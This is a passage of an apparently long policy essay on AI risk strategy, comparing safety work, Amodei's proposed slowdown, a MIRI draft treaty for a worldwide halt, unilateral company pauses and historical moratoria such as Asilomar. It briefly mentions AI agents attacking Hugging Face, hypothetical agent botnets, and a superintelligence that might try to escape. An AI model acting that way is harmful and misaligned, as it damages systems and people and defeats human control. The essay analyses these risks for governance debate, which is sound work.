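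People who want to limit the damage when a failure happens, which Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation, can dispute the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond is harder than making one, and that mitigation can delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they allow that some measures do both. Handles fixed to a cliff would make the climb safer and give a falling climber something to grab, and they say providing them could be a great idea. This is a large concession, because many real safety measures both prevent harm and limit it. For example, a company that can shut down its agents quickly prevents some attacks and cuts others short.

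Other critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, object to judging a policy by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but lowers the total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. We should obviously save the village. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as an objection to the third premise, but it seems to count against the second, because it shows that a worse first failure can come with a better overall outcome.

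They accept the verdict about the village but doubt that it applies to AI. Nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless, and losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They add that safety measures could bring the final disaster closer, because AI that seems safe attracts more investment. Other holists argue that a worse first failure teaches more, or that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider the second argument a dangerous gamble and the first naive, though they admit that they have no decisive argument against the first.

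Their reply about the village shows that the argument depends on how people would respond to an early disaster. Withholding safety measures could help only if the disaster made people stop or become much more careful. If they carried on as before, they would suffer the small disaster and still face the large one. With eight billion people alive, an early disaster that killed 100,000 would have to lower the later risk of extinction by only one in 80,000 to save as many lives in expectation. But good safety work also lowers the later risk, perhaps by far more, without those early deaths.

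People can also learn from failures that do no serious harm, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Letting a disaster happen as a warning makes sense only if people would ignore every smaller warning. And if continued development is certain to end in disaster, the obvious response is to stop. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that their argument might support. The argument is therefore a much better reason to halt development than to reject safety work. It also identifies a real weakness in the same-pace position, because safety measures that prevent small failures but not large ones may encourage people to go on to more dangerous systems.

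### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei spent years defending something close to the same-pace position. He and his co-founders set up Anthropic to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that companies would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top". In his September 2026 essay, he concludes that investing in risk prevention is not enough and that capabilities must also advance more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

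His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He fears that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. METR later found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which supports his claim about speed, but if Tadepalli is right, extra computing power explains much of the increase. In that case, limiting computing power for research would slow progress more than Amodei's explanation suggests.

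His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. This is a guess, and such harm would fall well short of extinction or a permanent loss of control. But he only needs to show that abilities are growing quickly while the faults remain. He notes that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame one careless company.

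He proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like that of employees, so that they can check whether the companies follow their own safety practices, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
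3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to The Indian Express, Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He opposes any slowdown that lets China overtake, and would keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Companies would use the time gained to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test their models for longer.

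Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He does not put a number on the reduction, and his essay contains no evidence that alignment research advances quickly enough for a year to make that much difference. His conclusion is still awkward for anyone who relies on premise 4. He has every commercial reason to believe that safety spending is sufficient, he has watched it closely for years, and he no longer believes it. (His later essay, in November, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.)

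Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him, but their agreement is limited. The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Amodei wants exemptions from competition law so that companies can coordinate, while Altman sees no need to wait for exemptions or legislation. Trump rejected new rules altogether and called fears about AI "a hoax". According to Ghaffary, Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes a passage from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

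Some critics suspect Amodei's motives. Karpf believes he is sincere but notes that every step would benefit Anthropic, which was then ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose from a slowdown than companies trying to catch up. These suspicions, like Karpf's doubts about evaluators without government backing, do not bear on Amodei's claim that capabilities are outrunning safety, which could be true even if he profits from making it.

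Opposing critics accept the diagnosis but consider the remedy too weak. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He says anyone who continues needs "a damn good reason". Amodei's reason is that careful companies improve the outcome. Like Decker's argument about rivals, this does not count against a halt that binds everyone.

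## Whether halting development would reduce the risk

No government has tried to stop AI development everywhere, so most of what people know about a binding halt comes from plans for one. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would stop AI from becoming more capable but leave existing systems in use.

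### How a worldwide halt would work

The treaty would limit the computing that goes into training a new model, counted in basic arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval, monitoring and approved training methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

These limits are well below the amount of computing developers already use. Training two freely available models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took four to five times the upper limit. People could keep using them, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will let developers achieve more with the same amount.

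Inspectors would focus on the specialised chips that AI companies use. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its top speed does roughly 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. Somebody with a small hidden cluster would therefore take a long time to break the treaty.

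This protection would not last if researchers kept finding better methods. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After five more years at that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21, and the same 16 chips could train it in six days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on more capable general AI, although they think restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would still allow self-driving cars and other narrow applications.

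Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblower tips to find the chips that companies already own. Research is harder to monitor than chips, but Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, few enough for governments to interview them.

If a country refused to join or openly broke the treaty, members would begin with export controls and sanctions. They could then disrupt its AI projects by other means, as countries have done over violations of arms-control agreements. Past action against nuclear programmes has included sabotage and air strikes, so enforcing a halt could start a war.

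The halt would last until the danger had passed, which could take decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a record of solving alignment problems over many years, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. As with the Statement on Superintelligence, much would depend on who decides that a consensus exists.

The ten-year pause that academics proposed in October 2026 relies more on hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who helped write the proposal, told Nautilus that the replacement chips would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training. A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, which makes production easier to control than research. But stopping production does not disable the training chips already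 in data centres, and Scher and colleagues say governments would have to find those too.

### Where the treaty could fail

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not exist, that the plan would give up the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. A country outside the treaty might build superintelligence, or a member might do so secretly. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a government that decided to break it could move quickly, perhaps before others could respond. Destroying the chips would give much more warning, since a country might need a decade to rebuild, but it would take away the AI services people use now.

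Secret violations of a halt are a realistic worry. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a hidden weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories because they use so much electricity, but research on better AI methods leaves far fewer traces.

The plan is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues say the halt has to come before anyone trains an AI that can do much of AI research itself, because such a system could keep improving methods on permitted chips. Their draft treaty mainly restricts training, and they admit that controlling the use of existing models would require more invasive measures. By August 2026, Claude was already doing most of the work on about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research and development tasks. If a government adopted the draft in a few years, it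 might leave the most dangerous activity, using existing models to do AI research, legal.

These weaknesses affect e_h, the share of the risk that a halt removes. Suppose the risk is 10% without a halt. Suppose also that it falls to 1% if a halt lasts 20 years, because researchers use the time well, but rises to 15% if the halt breaks down, because a hurried race follows. If the chance of a breakdown is 3% a year, or about 46% over 20 years, the overall risk is 7.4%, and the halt removes only about a quarter of the original risk. If the chance is 0.5% a year, the overall risk is 2.3%, and the halt removes over three-quarters.

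These figures are illustrative, but a halt would need an exceptionally reliable treaty to remove nine-tenths of the risk, as earlier examples assumed. A halt that removes a quarter of the risk may well be worse than good safety work, even for someone who thinks the risk is large.

### If only careful developers stop

A halt gains much less time if it leaves out capable developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

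A partial halt could also change who builds superintelligence. Bostrom warns that the work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. If a pause exempted national security, the work might move to the military, where he expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work.

The blogger Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause, ideally lasting decades, but opposes the demand that careful companies stop regardless of what their rivals do. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, calls this demand "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". If the world fails to agree on a pause, he wants careful companies to be in the lead. They could then stop just before reaching superintelligence and use their whole lead for alignment research on very advanced systems, which a company that had stopped years earlier could not do.

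Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that people who resign from AI companies and explain why obviously influence others. If he is right, a company that stops alone could make a worldwide pause more likely. Whether this reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how much more likely the pause becomes. Suppose the risk is 2% with a worldwide pause, 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 15% if a careless one does. If the chance of a worldwide pause is 10% while the careful company carries on, the overall risk is 9.2%. If the careful company stops and a careless one takes its place, the chance of a pause has to rise to about 45% to keep the overall risk from exceeding 9.2%.

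But if the careful company's own risk is 14%, only slightly lower than its rival's, the chance of a pause only has to rise to 17%. Both thresholds stay the same if all the risks are a tenth as large. So the case for stopping unilaterally depends less on the size of the danger than on how much difference a careful developer makes. People who think nobody can align a superintelligence in a race have good reason to stop regardless, but those who think care makes a large difference have good reason to continue unless they expect their example to be very influential.

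The benefits of a worldwide treaty are therefore no argument for a national halt.

### A halt that lasts too long

Many people now alive would die during a halt of several decades. If, as assumed earlier, a safe superintelligence would save nearly everyone who would otherwise die, and would arrive immediately without a halt, then each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.76% of the population. At a 1% risk of extinction, even a halt that removed all of the danger would do more harm than good if it lasted longer than about 16 months. At a 10% risk, the limit would be about 13 years.

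Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate their treaty. On these assumptions, that risk would justify a short halt, but not a 30-year one, to someone who counts only present people. It could justify a longer halt to the many people who also care about future generations. MIRI itself thinks extinction is the expected outcome, which is a stronger ground for the treaty. The case for a long halt is also stronger if the medical benefits would be smaller or arrive later than assumed, or if narrow AI could supply some of them during the halt.

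A halt could also outlast the reasons for it. Bostrom fears that a pause people accepted as brief might become a permanent ban, or that governments might keep extending it without ever calling it permanent.

A pause could slow AI progress by reducing investment, a worry that wolajacy raises. wolajacy attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment, and takes the recent crisis over Jensen Huang at Nvidia as a sign of how easily investors panic. If a pause caused an "AI winter", a long period in which investors stay away, cheaper computing would be the only source of progress left.

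Even so, the halt would be temporary. If investment fell by 90% and never recovered, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, developers could afford as much computing as before after about seven years. If investment fell by 99%, it would take about 13 years. Chips might improve more slowly without AI companies to buy them, so the delay could be longer. But even seven years is within the range that supporters of a halt are asking for.

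Katja Grace doubts that a halt would last extremely long. She compares worrying that it would to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you can never get warm again. She also sees no reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a later one.

She is probably right that "never" is unlikely, but bans on attractive technologies can last a long time. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and the ban lasted more than half a century. Superintelligence would be far more valuable than faster flights, and rival countries would have far more reason to restart development. But a government would still have to decide that the danger had passed, and officials get more blame for allowing a disaster than for prolonging a delay.

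Grace also claims that too much regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little. This follows easily if future generations count, because a delay would do them little harm, while extinction would prevent them from existing. It does not follow for someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts only present people, because a ten-year delay could then lose several times as many expected lives as the catastrophe.

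### If investment collapses

A halt could damage the economy even if development later resumed. Bostrom lists recession and general pessimism among its possible effects, and thinks they could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* cites The Economist's estimate that American households would lose 8% of their wealth if the AI boom ended like the dot-com boom.

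American household wealth is roughly $180 trillion, so the loss would be about $42,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, a halt is worth that loss if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.4 percentage points. Removing half of a 1% risk would just meet that threshold, and removing half of a 10% risk would far exceed it. The comparison is rough, because a fall in share prices is not the same as a loss of goods and services, and because markets could crash without a halt.

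The Indian Express column argues that a crash would leave useful infrastructure behind. Fibre-optic cables overbuilt during the dot-com boom later made internet access cheap, and idle data centres could run programs for drug discovery or climate research. A halt on training would also leave AI companies free to sell their existing models. Investors who had paid for much better models would still lose money, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would harm industry and financial markets.

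### Who would control the halt

To stop AI development everywhere, a government would have to know where the chips are and what researchers are working on. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed for this could make the future more totalitarian.

Scher and colleagues agree that officials could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with hardly any public oversight. A halt, they argue, would give societies time to decide who should have that control. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts some nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance.

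Their reply is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Readers who think it is distant or unlikely would be accepting definite surveillance to avoid a dictatorship that might never arise. The treaty also gives two governments, one of them authoritarian, the leading role on its governing council, and they could use that role to decide what AI everyone else may have.

The ban on research is partly a way to limit surveillance. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous AI, and Scher and colleagues say monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. A treaty that allowed research might therefore require monitoring far more people later.

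Milder plans, such as Amodei's waiting period for new models, raise similar worries. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His objection about officials applies more strongly to a halt, because officials who can forbid all progress have more power than officials who can delay it by 90 days. Careful design, such as giving courts and several countries a say, could reduce this danger, but no design could remove it, because a halt works only if someone has the power to enforce it.

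### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

On 30 November 2026, during a two-day public exchange about a halt, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

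On 1 December, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project with his plan for an immediate pause and a deal with China. He argued that pausing early would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The plan aimed to prevent anyone from building an existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build one safely.

Only Amodei's first reason depends on other countries continuing development. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects that he would not. If he would not, his case against a binding halt rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that careful companies can make it safe. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if he is wrong about safety. The promise to stop would be more reassuring if Anthropic had said what evidence would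 lead it to do so.

Much of the dispute is about how long alignment will take. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal, whereas Lifland expects alignment to take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. The table shows why this matters, using a 10% starting risk and illustrative rates of safety progress.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Risk after six months | Risk after one year | Risk after ten years |
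|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 9% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 3.2% | 1% | Almost zero |

If safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, a country with a one-year lead can use that year to remove most of the risk on its own. If it removes 10%, a year makes little difference, and only a long international agreement can make the risk small. Nobody has measured this rate. Hubinger admits that there is not yet a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which makes 90% hard to believe but does not show that 10% is right.

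Estimates of the American lead also differ. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* puts the gap at only a few months. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially when measured by how far China could push the frontier by itself. These estimates may be compatible, because a company that learns from its rivals' models can stay a few months behind them but would probably slow down with nothing new to copy. An American pause might therefore gain more time than the present gap suggests.

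A developer can also lose its lead through theft. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety, there is a good chance the system would leak or be stolen (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is a serious problem for Alexander's fallback plan and Bostrom's late pause, because both would hold back the most dangerous systems when they are most worth stealing. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), Christiano says developers should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough to allow a stop later.

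### Whether governments would agree

Lifland's plan needs China's agreement, but Nautilus notes that the Chinese and US governments have both refused to slow AI through regulation. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called Amodei's first proposal a "Cold War playbook".

That response is limited evidence of how China would react to a treaty, because Amodei's plan was meant to keep China behind. A Chinese leader could reject it and still accept a treaty that halted development in both countries. However, making a treaty fair to China, for example by giving up the American lead, would make it harder for an American president to sign.

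There are some signs of cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. A hotline could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it does not limit what either builds.

The Indian Express column reports that voters in the November 2026 US midterm elections rewarded candidates who opposed unchecked AI, and that Democrats, who will control the next Congress, want to regulate it. Governors and governors-elect in nine states have promised or imposed pauses on new data centres, which affect 41% of planned American capacity. These pauses are partly a response to anger about electricity bills. They would slow the growth of computing power but would not stop companies from training models in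 existing data centres.

Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton thinks Congress has "maybe a year" to act. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimates that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nothing slows it down. He argues that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe would then require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to 12 months. He advises campaigners to concentrate on AI companies and California, and to lobby the federal government for a pause if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If he is right about the timing, a treaty that takes years to negotiate would come too late unless a temporary pause came first. If superintelligence is further away, governments have time to build up to a treaty in stages, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

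### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, and decided for itself when to resume. The pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly without losing its place, but it shows little about a halt of several years, which would give competitors time to overtake.

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, except for safety research.

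Using a model, Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are uncertain and come from a group that favours a pause. Still, they give a good reason not to judge a pause by its length, because a company that stops one training run can keep improving its methods.

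Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed a new model by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. It is much harder to tell whether the company gave up anything important. Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

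An earlier delay may have been a bigger sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Companies will therefore sometimes give up an advantage for safety. But in each case the company chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, so these cases don't show whether rivals would obey a rule they disliked.

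### Earlier moratoria

Supporters of a pause often mention Asilomar. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety built up.

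The moratorium shows that researchers can stop promising work before anyone has been hurt, and that a pause need not become permanent. But it lasted only about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment. Most of the scientists worked at universities and depended on public grants, whereas AI companies have investors to repay. The scientists also had a workable safeguard when the moratorium ended, because they could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI researchers have no equivalent for a superintelligence, which might actively try to escape. Asilomar also led to safeguards that increase with the danger, which is closer to what the same-pace position recommends than to an indefinite halt.

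A halt between rival powers has a less encouraging precedent. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without inspections, while they negotiated a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Within two months of resuming, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever built.

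The moratorium kept the three countries from testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, and in 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and the countries continued those for decades. They gave up less by stopping tests than they would by halting AI development, because they could still build weapons they had already designed. Even so, they agreed to a lasting ban only where they could catch each other cheating from a distance. A training run produces no fallout or shock wave, so a halt on AI development would need inspectors inside the data centres from the beginning.
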